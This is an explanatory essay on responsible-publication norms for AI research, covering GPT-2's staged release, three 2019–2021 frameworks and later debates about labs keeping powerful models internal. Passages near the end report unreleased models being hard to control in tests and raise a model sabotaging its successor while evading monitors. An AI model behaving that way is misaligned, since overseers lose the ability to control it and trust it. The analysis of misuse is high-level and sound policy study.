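# Proposals for responsible publication of AI research: Whittlestone and Ovadya, Shevlane and Dafoe, and the Partnership on AI

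## Why AI researchers began to question open publication

Publication norms are a research field's shared expectations about what its members publish, when, in what detail and to whom. Artificial intelligence (AI) research has long favoured openness. Between 2019 and 2021, three groups proposed ways to decide when AI researchers should hold something back because others might misuse it, meaning deliberately use it to cause harm. The groups were Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with a wide range of partner organisations. The Partnership also dealt with some of the separate problems raised by accidents and side effects of research. All three groups wrote after a dispute in February 2019 over the research lab OpenAI's decision not to release its language model GPT-2 in full.

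### What AI researchers share, and why

An AI project can produce a paper, code, a dataset and a trained model. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation based on 42 interviews with members of the field, Shevlane describes how researchers usually publish their work. They write up an experiment in about eight pages and submit it to a conference such as NeurIPS, where reviewers judge its scientific merit. They also upload their code to a public site such as GitHub, and colleagues expect them to share any new dataset they build.

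Researchers often also upload the trained model, which consists of a code file that defines the model's structure and a very long list of numbers called the model weights (or parameters). The weights set the strength of the connections inside the neural network. Finding them through training can take weeks for a large model and cost thousands of dollars or more. Anyone who downloads the weights can run or alter the model straight away, without having to build and train it from the description in the paper. This is why so much of the argument about misuse concerns weights.

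Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, give two main reasons why researchers usually share their work. Sharing spreads the benefits of research across society, and it lets other researchers criticise the work and build on it. Researchers feel strongly about this. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cite the field's backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that planned to publish under closed access. They also observe that few researchers or labs always publish fully runnable systems, often for practical or commercial reasons. Google, for example, has kept a large collection of labelled images for its own researchers.

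Partial secrecy already existed, but withholding work because of its risk to society was new. Shevlane knew of no attempt before 2019 to reorganise the sharing of AI research around such risks. Miles Brundage and colleagues had raised the idea in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or abstain from publishing a finding for security reasons, but left the question open. Some of Brundage's co-authors worked at OpenAI.

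### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a few opening lines, GPT-2 could continue in coherent prose for a page or more. Getting a good sample usually took a few tries, and the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, but earlier systems had done much worse.

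OpenAI published a technical paper and a far smaller version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (first reported as 117 million). It withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It said it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. The lab conceded that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

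After initially refusing to release the full GPT-2 model, OpenAI adopted a procedure called staged release in May 2019. It would publish successively more powerful versions of a system and check for misuse between stages. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August, and gave selected partners early access to larger versions for research. It released the full model on 5 November 2019, nearly nine months after announcing GPT-2.

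OpenAI reported that in a Cornell University survey, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version. The lab took the small difference as a reason to go ahead with the release. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2, meaning train it further on chosen texts, to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, well short of the 99.9% or more that the lab had said in August a working detector would probably need. OpenAI also asked for common standards for studying bias in language models. By then it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had done it.

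That absence of evidence does not show whether the model was harmless or the delay prevented harm. OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat, and for most of the nine months the public had only the smaller versions.

Meanwhile, by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month two graduate students at Brown University put their own version of the full-sized model online, and in September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model of the same kind. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that such models contributed to the decision to publish the original. Shevlane calls staged release a partial success, and estimates that without it malicious actors could have downloaded a comparable model about four to seven months earlier.

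### The first objections and OpenAI's answer

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that the reaction among academic language researchers was mostly negative. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

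The best-known criticism came from the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton. In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, Lipton (2019) agreed that realistic machine-written text posed some risk to society, as he had thought since 2015, when he trained networks to fabricate product reviews. But he was puzzled about the point of withholding GPT-2. He wrote that the model was good but ordinary science, and that any of dozens of equally strong labs might produce something similar in a month or two. He also thought OpenAI had probably orchestrated the media coverage, and he saw the episode as part of a pattern in which the lab used its blog to win outsize attention for immature work. When a reader pointed out that OpenAI had acknowledged that others could replicate the model and wanted to start a discussion, Lipton replied that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start one.

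His forecast was about half right. Several labs built comparable models within months, but nobody released one for public download until August. Some labs followed OpenAI's example and deliberately withheld theirs, so OpenAI's policy had some effect.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, objected to how OpenAI withheld the model, though it took no position on whether withholding it was correct. OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model before other researchers could, and the coverage included a headline about a coming robot apocalypse. It had supported its warnings with a list of bullet points, but EFF wanted a rigorous risk assessment. Without the model, outside researchers could neither check the risks nor work on defences. EFF also feared that other corporate labs would treat the decision as permission to publish less. It asked OpenAI to give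 academics full access and to consult more widely before making such a choice again.

OpenAI addressed some of this criticism. Its May plan set out a path to full release, which EFF had said in February was missing. Its partnerships gave some outsiders access, but Shevlane found that the restricted access it offered pushed at least one academic team to build its own model.

OpenAI answered the charge that withholding GPT-2 was futile by describing the decision as practice. Its announcement called the decision an experiment, and the lab said it was unsure that the decision was right. It expected the field to need a considered way of handling publication as systems grew stronger. The senior employee whom Shevlane interviewed said that if researchers did not start changing their norms while the effort looked like a joke, they would not be ready in five years, when it mattered. The same employee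 said that withholding the model was partly symbolic, and that OpenAI wanted to frame the subject before Google released something similar. Critics who suspected a bid for publicity were therefore right that OpenAI wanted attention, though it is harder to establish from interviews with its own staff whether it wanted attention for the norms or for itself.

The practice argument did persuade at least one person who could have spoiled the plan. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish the result unless someone changed his mind. OpenAI's head of policy called him and described how propagandists might use such a model, and Leahy still leaned towards release. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, told him that the direct harm from GPT-2 would probably be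 small. What mattered, the researcher said, was that labs get used to caution before they build something more dangerous. Leahy kept his model private. (It turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's.)

OpenAI took a different approach with its next language model, GPT-3, announced in 2020. It kept the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through an online interface, where staff could monitor users and cut them off. It used staged release again in 2021, for an image model. Staged release depends on keeping the larger versions secure until their release, as Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Her example was Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked in 2022, 12 days after the company Stability AI began offering it in hosted form only.

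### A dinner in March 2019

A few weeks after the GPT-2 announcement, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI invited members of the field to dinner and had them play the review panel of an imaginary technology company. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley (2019) report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that each group received a hypothetical breakthrough, for example in generating video or automatically finding software vulnerabilities, and had to decide whether to publish the paper, code, training data and finished model.

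Participants across the groups asked how likely and how serious misuse would be, and what good uses would be lost during a delay. Many expected that if one lab withheld its work, another would publish something similar within months or a few years. So it made more sense to consider delaying publication than suppressing it, and to ask what defences people could build in the time gained. Several doubted that a lab could keep a large project secret for long. Many also thought it easier to prevent harm when designing a project than after finishing it.

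A short survey afterwards found them still divided. Of 20 researchers, one group held that openness was still the best norm in almost all cases, another thought a review before publication might be useful, and a third preferred sharing within trusted circles. They agreed that any restrictions on openness should follow common standards rather than each organisation's own. The organisers called the sample unscientific, and guests at a dinner on this subject are unlikely to be typical of the profession. But the division has lasted, and participants in the discussions behind *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) differed over whether openness should be mandatory or conditional.

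### Precedents in biology and computer security

Other fields had dealt with dangerous knowledge long before AI research did. Biologists sort microorganisms into risk groups, and organisations such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention define the safety level for each. At level 1, a researcher can work at an open bench. Ebola belongs to level 4, which requires special clothing, entry through an airlock and special waste disposal. These rules mainly govern how people handle microbes, but AI researchers could still borrow the idea of graded precautions set by a body outside the lab.

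Computer security is a closer parallel to the problem of publication. Researchers who find a flaw in software tell those who can fix it before they tell the public, which is known as coordinated or responsible disclosure. Specialised response teams help to pass on the warning. The practice deals with an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. AI research can create such hazards too. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention that even the idea of using cloned voices for phishing can be a hazard, because some criminals might not have thought of it.

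OpenAI had described its February decision as an experiment in responsible disclosure. EFF rejected the comparison with software flaws because a vendor can repair a flaw, but nobody can fix the public's willingness to believe a fake article. Leibowicz and colleagues also found the analogy inexact, but thought it useful for asking how much lead time defenders need. Ovadya and Whittlestone caution more generally that just because a practice exists in another field does not mean that people there follow it, or that it does more good than harm.

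### Three proposals

Whittlestone, at the University of Cambridge, and Ovadya, of the Thoughtful Technology Project, published their paper on openness and prudence in October 2019, three months after their longer study of synthetic media. They asked why people disagree about publication and what changing publication norms would involve in practice.

In January 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe, both at the University of Oxford, asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers or defenders more. Much of the dispute over GPT-2 had been about this question. They doubted that AI researchers could simply adopt the common answer from computer security, where disclosure often favours defence.

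The Partnership on AI followed with *Managing the Risks of AI Research* on 6 May 2021. Lancaster University's research archive credits the paper to Joseph Lindley and Rosie Campbell. By then OpenAI had joined the Partnership's project on publication norms, and NeurIPS had begun to ask authors for statements on the broader impact of their work. According to the Partnership's announcement, the paper is about how "AI research can be disseminated responsibly" given its potential for misuse. The three proposals are not fully independent, since Ovadya contributed to the Partnership's paper and Shevlane gave feedback on it.

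## Whittlestone and Ovadya on the options between openness and secrecy

The 2018 Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI contains two ethical principles that are hard to follow at once. Under the principle of democratic participation, AI research "should remain open and accessible to all". Under the principle of prudence, when people are very likely to misuse an AI system in ways that endanger public health or safety, "it is prudent to restrict open access and public dissemination". The prudence principle applies only under that condition, so the two need not conflict often, but they do when people disagree about whether the condition holds.

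Whittlestone and Ovadya began their October 2019 paper with these principles but did not choose between them, either there or in their longer July paper. The July paper dealt mainly with synthetic media, meaning audio, video, images and text that a machine has generated or altered.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Whittlestone and Ovadya suspected that most disagreements about openness come from different factual beliefs about how large the risks are, whether restricting research reduces them, and what the field will need later. Some people, though, treat openness as a fundamental value and will oppose any restriction on principle.

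Publishing AI research risks letting criminals or propagandists use it. Restricting it could leave a few rich labs and countries in control of how AI develops, and a lab that withholds a system can make the public think the system is more threatening than it is. People who expect serious harm soon may accept some concentration of power to prevent it. That tradeoff is harder to justify if misuse seems far off, especially if labs can reassess the danger later.

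People also disagree, as they did over GPT-2, about whether delaying publication gives defenders useful time or just lets another group publish first. OpenAI's case for practising early is more convincing to people who expect far more dangerous systems soon than to those who expect them late or never.

If this diagnosis is right, evidence could narrow the disagreement. Whittlestone and Ovadya offered it only as a hypothesis, but a survey from the same autumn gives some indication of whether it is right. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, including Dafoe, describes the survey. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the full GPT-2, they emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

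Of the respondents, 59% agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat) that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, a serious and informed discussion of the ethical implications of publishing a piece of work. 84% thought that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% thought that they must always share the trained model. Respondents generally wanted to encourage sharing of code, training data and trained models without requiring it. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly.

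Because the 84% and the 59% add up to 143%, at least about two in five respondents must have held both views. The profession therefore does not seem to have split into separate camps for openness and caution. Support for review was also higher among people who knew more about AI safety research or wanted the field to give it higher priority. This fits the idea that beliefs about risk drive opinions on publication, although wanting more safety research can also reflect a person's values.

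The survey cannot confirm the diagnosis, because neither question was about whether withholding research works. Someone can also agree to a review without agreeing to withhold anything, since they may expect the review to end in publication. The people who replied were more often academics, and less cited, than those who did not.

### What, when and to whom

The gap between 84% and 22% suggests researchers already thought of publication as several decisions. Ovadya and Whittlestone had set out these decisions in July because they believed a choice between "release" and "don't release" polarises people.

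| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Content | A system ready to run; a system that others can modify; source code; training data; a trained model; a paper, in more or less detail; ideas for harmful uses |
| Timing | At once; on a set later date; after a regular review of the risk, for example every two months; after an outside event, such as a replication by someone else; in stages of increasing power |
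| Distribution | The public, with more or less publicity; people who apply and win approval case by case; people or organisations that have passed an audit for a given safety level; trusted groups that researchers form among themselves |

A lab can combine these options. It might publish a paper today, give the trained model to a few approved researchers next month, and reconsider a public release every two months after that.

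Whittlestone and Ovadya put five questions to the field: what the options are, when to use each one, what process to use for deciding, who should take part, and who should manage and pay for it all. They answered only the first in detail.

Whittlestone and Ovadya also looked to fields with longer experience of managing research risks. Institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects, exempt proposals with minimal risk, give slightly riskier ones a quick review and examine the rest in full. They can also suspend studies they have already approved. A similar board for AI could assess projects before they start, when stopping one would not remove anything from the published record. This would be difficult because AI researchers often build general capabilities, and nobody can list the uses of a general capability in advance.

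The question about management and money mattered to researchers who shared sensitive models on request, because they had to check for themselves whether an applicant was malicious, often by looking the person up on Google. Ovadya and Whittlestone wanted someone to fund a common vetting system. They thought better procedures might even make research more open, since organisations were already withholding results on their own.

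### Voice cloning on the way to harm

The right option depends partly on how the research could help someone do harm. Ovadya and Whittlestone adapted three categories from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on information hazards. Research creates a product hazard when it produces software that people can use directly for harm, even if they have little skill or are only doing it for fun. It creates a data hazard when it produces detailed material, such as code or a trained model, that a technically competent adversary could turn into a weapon without employing top researchers. It creates an attention hazard when it alerts people to a harmful use they had not thought of.

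Measures against one hazard can make another worse. A lab that keeps quiet about voice-cloning scams avoids giving criminals the idea, but phone companies may do nothing about callers who fake their numbers until the public is worried about these scams.

Experts at a 2026 workshop proposed a compromise for sharing risk models, which are structured estimates of how a hazard could lead to harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 22 participants wanted to share the broad insights widely and keep detailed scenarios and figures for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted to vary the detail with each recipient's security clearance or legal mandate. Participants also suggested legal protection for anyone who discloses a risk before a remedy exists, because without it people are safer saying nothing. Under such a scheme, an expert could warn the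 phone companies privately, but a private warning would not create the public pressure that might make them act.

Ovadya and Whittlestone divided the path from hazard to harm into awareness, deployment and sustained use, with voice cloning as their running example. They did not say which release options help at each step.

A criminal must first know about voice cloning and believe it would be useful. Groups that already edit recordings for political manipulation are likely to notice a good demonstration. A junior scammer may also have to persuade a superior that the new method is worth the cost. A lab can make these steps less likely by leaving harmful uses out of its paper and not seeking publicity. By July 2019 it was rather late for that, since the press had already reported thefts that used synthetic voices.

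Next the criminal has to turn the technique into a working scam, and release choices have the most effect at this step. If a lab publishes only a paper, the criminal needs someone who can rebuild the system from the description. If the lab also releases code and a trained model, a competent programmer may be enough. If it offers a free program with no checks, anyone can do it.

The lab could instead run the system on its own computers and require consent. Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company, made users speak particular phrases rather than accepting any recording, which made it harder to clone the voice of someone who had not agreed. But if a lab releases the code and model, a skilled user may be able to remove such a check.

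Some conditions that affect misuse are outside the lab's control. Phone-scam gangs are already organised in a way that would let them use cloned voices, and in the United States in 2019 it was easy to make a call appear to come from a relative's number. A lab cannot change either condition by withholding a model, but delaying release until a set date could give phone companies time to make numbers harder to fake.

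Finally, criminals will keep using cloned voices only if it is profitable or they think it is. A lab can reduce the return by marking the audio its system produces, not trying to defeat detection software, and storing a record of every clip. Giving early access to people who build detectors would also help. These measures work best while the lab's version is the easiest to get.

Ovadya and Whittlestone call this progression an access ratchet because once people have easy access to a technology, it is generally impossible to take it away. Access to synthetic faces had expanded quickly. Specialists had been able to generate fairly good ones for more than a year before websites let anyone make them with a click. People who ran fake accounts had often used photographs of real people, which an investigator could trace with a reverse image search, but a generated face has no original photograph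 to find.

Whittlestone and Ovadya also use the ratchet to answer researchers who say a technique must be safe because nobody has misused it. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expression in live video, was three years old, but its inventors had not shared their code and no one had made it into an easy-to-use product. People may not have misused it because there was no such product, in which case the lack of misuse would be little evidence of what would happen after a release.

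### Four difficulties

Ovadya and Whittlestone admitted that limiting access to research faces serious obstacles, and named four.

- The composition problem: two pieces of research can each look innocent and still enable serious misuse when someone combines them.
- The slow drip problem: research advances in small steps, so it is hard to say which step is the dangerous one.
- The conflation problem: the goal of a whole field may itself be a weapon. A machine that holds convincing conversations can support people or manipulate them on a large scale.
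- The defector problem: if some researchers agree not to pursue or publish something, others may ignore the agreement and gain a competitive edge.

They replied that careful release could reduce harm without solving any of these problems, as long as it slowed the spread of misuse. That is a fair answer to the defector problem, because a few months' delay is useful if defenders use the time. It is a weaker answer to the composition problem, because a reviewer who looks at one paper at a time, as in the pre-publication review that 59% of the survey's respondents supported, may have no reason to delay either of two papers that are dangerous in combination. It is weaker still for the conflation problem, because a delay postpones the good uses along with the bad ones.

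### Models that stay inside the lab

It is no longer reasonable to doubt, as it was in 2019, that the field will soon need norms for much more dangerous systems. In November 2026, the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

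The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But the power of the models is public knowledge. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. People who wanted to develop publication norms early were right that powerful systems were coming.

However, the 2019 papers were mainly about outsiders misusing what a lab publishes, which turned out to be only part of the problem. Mills's sources also said that the new models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, which is a danger even if the lab never releases them. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

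The harms of secrecy look larger too. In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, Bengio and Stix (October 2025) described private development inside AI companies as a serious threat to society. Bengio summed up their case as a call for transparency and effective public oversight.

Charlotte Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research, had made a fuller argument that April in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). In 2019 the worry about concentrated power was that a few labs would control access to new research. The paper explains how secrecy could increase that power. A company can use its best system for AI research, its scarcest and most valuable kind of labour. The leading company then pulls further ahead and has less reason to sell the system. Outsiders can't see what the system can do or how the company uses it,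 so the company could gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions before anyone noticed. Stix and colleagues concede that the public knows very little about how companies use AI internally, so they were warning about incentives rather than reporting something that had happened.

They recommend "targeted transparency", in which a company would describe an advanced system's capabilities, test results and safety measures to selected staff and government agencies before using it internally. Whittlestone and Ovadya's 2019 list of options includes audiences of this kind but no such document, because they were considering which research outputs to release. A lab that has decided not to release a model may have only information about it left to share.

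Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a waiting period before a lab may use a new model to help build a more capable one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) would also require that the public have had the model for at least 90 days. Labs could build safeguards before releasing it, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research. Patel argues that if a company's monitors cannot catch a model helping a user make a bioweapon, they cannot catch it sabotaging its own successor either.

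This is a good argument against treating internal use as the cautious option, but it does not quite establish that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous for the lab. Public release exposes a model to determined strangers who try one prompt after another, whereas a company can choose and monitor its staff. How much this difference matters depends on whether companies do monitor them. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who warn that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

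### Who decides, and by what rule

The obvious objection to both papers is that a lab with a finished voice-cloning model could work through the publication options, the hazards and the path to harm and still not know whether to publish. Whittlestone and Ovadya anticipated this. In July they listed a "release rubric", meaning guidelines for when to use each option, among the things the field still had to create. In October they wrote that they wanted to make the discussion more nuanced and were not trying to settle when or how researchers should publish.

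I think that is a reasonable defence of two short papers.

 

Two people who disagree about the voice model can use the structure to find out whether they differ over what criminals can do or over what a delay would achieve. But a list of options without a rule for choosing among them leaves the choice to whoever holds the model. For example, under Google's policy at the time, which both papers quote, the company reviewed the potential for abuse before sharing research, and considered the scale of the benefits and harms, how unusual the work was and what could reduce the risk. Google weighed these factors itself and did not publish how much weight it gave each one.

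Whittlestone and Ovadya recognized that a lab could use fear of misuse as an excuse for keeping its advances to itself. They wanted established processes and institutions to prevent this, but they left the design of those processes to others.

In July 2026 Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a procedure for deciding how much to disclose, for research on AI safety and alignment only. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) starts with four levels of disclosure. Researchers can publish everything, publish with the dangerous details removed, share sensitive material with vetted outsiders, or delay release while announcing what they are withholding and why. The 2019 menu already allowed these four combinations, but the procedure for choosing among them is new.

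To restrict anything, researchers must convene a committee of at least three: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study, and an outside expert on the subject. The members complete and sign a form with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
2. how plausible the harm is and how bad it would be
3. whether removing details or controlling access would reduce the risk
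4. which level of disclosure they have chosen
5. a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction

If any part is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction, so those who want secrecy must justify it. A public log then records the kinds of material the researchers are withholding, the level of restriction, the review date, and who signed. Others can challenge the restriction itself, the committee's independence, or a restriction that has passed its review date. A challenge goes to a new committee, and at least half its members must have had no part in the original decision. For claims that will justify deploying a system or making policy, Navaie requires a standing body that keeps minutes.

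This answers the question of who decides much more fully than anyone did in 2019, and the review date makes it harder for a temporary restriction to become permanent because nobody revisits it. The committee has to estimate the harm, but Navaie still sets no threshold above which it should withhold the work.

The committee may also lack independence. When the relevant knowledge is proprietary, a company's own safety team can take the outside expert's place. Navaie requires a named external reviewer only for more serious claims, such as the claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic failure. For lesser claims, all three members could work for the company that wants to keep the material secret. The procedure also applies only to research presented as a contribution to safety or alignment, so a company that keeps a powerful model to itself and publishes nothing about it would have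 no reason to convene a committee.

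## Shevlane and Dafoe on whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the reasons for publishing software flaws carry over to AI. Computer-security researchers who practise coordinated disclosure eventually publish a flaw because they think that attackers will probably find it anyway, that defenders cannot fix what they do not know about, and that a system is not secure if its safety depends on nobody learning how it works. In 2019 several teams gave the same reasons for publishing language models.

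### The argument borrowed from computer security

A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a language model that writes fake news articles, because they thought defenders should study the kind of system a propagandist would use. In June 2019 they published the code and the smaller versions, and they later gave the weights of the largest version to more than 30 research teams that applied. Rowan Zellers, a PhD student on the team, defended the decision in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient. He argued that a serious adversary could easily build a bigger model, since the largest version of Grover had cost only about $35,000 to train. Grover was also the best available detector of its own articles, with an accuracy of at least 92%, and Zellers feared that withholding it would mainly hamper defenders. But he also called for shared norms that would discourage people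 from releasing an attack before there was a defence against it.

Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI for delaying the release of GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his team published CTRL, Salesforce's language model, he accepted that they were dangerous but saw this as a reason for more openness. He wrote that, as in security research, people needed access to the tools to expose misuse and guard against it.

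Two Brown University students copied GPT-2, and in *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing. Neither student had worked on language models before, so they concluded that a great many other people could do the same. Gokaslan also told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a software flaw, far less than OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2.

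However, the students had more than OpenAI's paper to work from. They adapted Grover's published code, kept most of its settings, and used computing that Google provides to researchers. Criminals could have downloaded the same code, so the students were right that others could make a copy, but this was possible partly because Grover's team had already published.

### What each side gains

Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to compare how much disclosing a piece of knowledge helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. They called this the offense-defense balance of knowledge, adapting a term that international relations scholars use for weapons such as the machine gun.

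How much publication helps attackers depends heavily on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. It also depends on whether attackers can absorb and apply what they read. Someone who lacks the expertise or hardware to act on a paper may still be able to use a finished tool. Attackers can sometimes use defensive work as well, since a forger can learn what to avoid from the design of a detector.

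The same two factors apply to defenders. If they already know about a danger, a warning adds nothing. Three more factors determine whether they can do anything with the knowledge:

- **Resources:** how many more people will work on a solution because of the publication.
- **Solutions:** whether a good defence exists at all. Some weaknesses are superficial, while others are part of how a system works.
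- **Spread:** how hard it is to get the defence to everyone who needs it. A website's owner can change its code in one place, but a new lock has to go into every door.

The more harm an attack could do, the more it matters whether publication favors attackers or defenders. Researchers can also try to shift the balance toward defenders, for example by putting extra work into defensive tools and publishing only those.

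### The Goldilocks zone

Publication makes the most difference to attackers who are skilled enough to use the published knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone. They drew it as a curve without numerical values, so the numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Attackers | Able to attack without publication | Able to attack with publication | Added by publication |
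|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unskilled | 0 (0%) | 2 (2%) | 2 |
| 50 mid-skilled | 5 (10%) | 30 (60%) | 25 |
| 5 experts | 4.5 (90%) | 5 (100%) | 0.5 |

In this example, publication adds an average of 27.5 attackers, 25 of them mid-skilled. The claim that a serious adversary could build the system anyway is true of the experts, but we can infer little from it about everyone else.

The zone shifts with the kind of knowledge published. If the researchers also released a simple tool that 40% of the unskilled could use, that group would add 40 new attackers instead of two. If the work contained an insight that no attacker could have reached alone, publication would add all five experts. So code matters most to people with little skill, weights to people who cannot afford the training, and a new idea to people who are already close to the frontier. But the table shows only the number of attackers, not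 the damage they could do, and one expert working for a government might do more harm than all 25 attackers in the middle group.

### Software, viruses, locks and bombs

The framework explains why publishing software flaws often helps defenders. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, because finding a bug is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

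Other fields lack some of these advantages. Research on how to make a dangerous virus may bring little defensive benefit if nobody can develop a vaccine, as with HIV. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and replace locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he was following the custom of his own field, where repairs are easy.

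Nuclear engineering is the extreme case. Had someone published how to enrich uranium in the 1960s, countries such as India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities and hardly better able to protect their own. The design of a centrifuge does not help anyone build a bunker. (Shevlane and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons can deter an attack, which complicates the picture.)

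### A faked voice on the telephone

In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone and defraud a company. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse will be like this, because AI automates tasks that normally take a person and can therefore stand in for one on the phone, on social media or at an online bank. Telling the public to trust less is a poor remedy, since people may stop believing true information too.

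Automatic detection is the usual answer, but a detector of cloned voices would have to listen in on calls, would use a lot of computing power and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also train their systems to get past it. When Grover's makers used their detector to filter out the articles it could recognise, they found the remaining ones harder to detect unless they also trained the detector on many of those. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as a reason not to make a detector freely available, although Zellers had cited how well Grover works as a detector as a reason to release it.

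A lab with a new voice-cloning model could apply the factors as follows. Phone scammers probably could not invent the method themselves, so counterfactual possession is low, but a competent programmer could apply it with the published weights. Banks and phone companies already know about the threat from the press, so publication would alert them to little. Some defences exist, such as requiring a second check before a large payment, but each company has to adopt them separately and most families will not bother. On these assumptions, publishing the weights helps attackers more than defenders. A paper without the code and weights would help scammers less and might still help people who build detectors, so publishing only the paper could help defenders more than attackers.

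Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They also point out that the defenders will sometimes be large technology companies. Facebook, for example, employed many AI researchers who might have reached the same insight on their own, so publishing it would help defenders less.

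Shevlane and Dafoe do not say how large a "significant fraction" is, and they argue from a handful of examples without measuring anything. Their conclusion covers only deliberate misuse, leaving out unemployment, military instability, and the benefits of openness unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress. A publication could therefore harm security on balance and still be worth making.

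They also warn against judging a paper by the weaknesses of one model. Some people said GPT-2 would be useless for propaganda because its text was hard to steer, but within months Grover and CTRL could write text to fit a given headline. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to assess the family of methods that is likely to follow. This partly addresses the slow drip problem that Ovadya and Whittlestone raised, though it requires researchers to predict where their field is going.

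### "Someone else will publish it"

Shevlane and Dafoe exclude from their framework the common argument that a paper will make no difference because another group will soon publish the same thing, or because the existing literature already contains most of it. They say researchers should ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

The rule guards against a situation where ten labs all publish something that each would have preferred to keep back, because each expects one of the others to publish it. The copying of GPT-2 shows how this happens. The students who copied it could point to how easy replication was partly because Grover's makers had made the same point and then published.

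But a lab that follows the rule while its rivals ignore it may delay its own publication without protecting anyone. And the field cannot withdraw papers that are already public, so it is odd to exclude the existing literature as well.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, took the opposite approach by building a mathematical model that accounts for other people's releases. In it, a lab has an AI model with both good and harmful uses. The lab can keep the AI model on its own servers, give it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publish the weights at once with safeguards, or publish them with hardly any restrictions. The choice affects defenders scattered across many organisations, opportunistic attackers, and sophisticated adversaries such as states.

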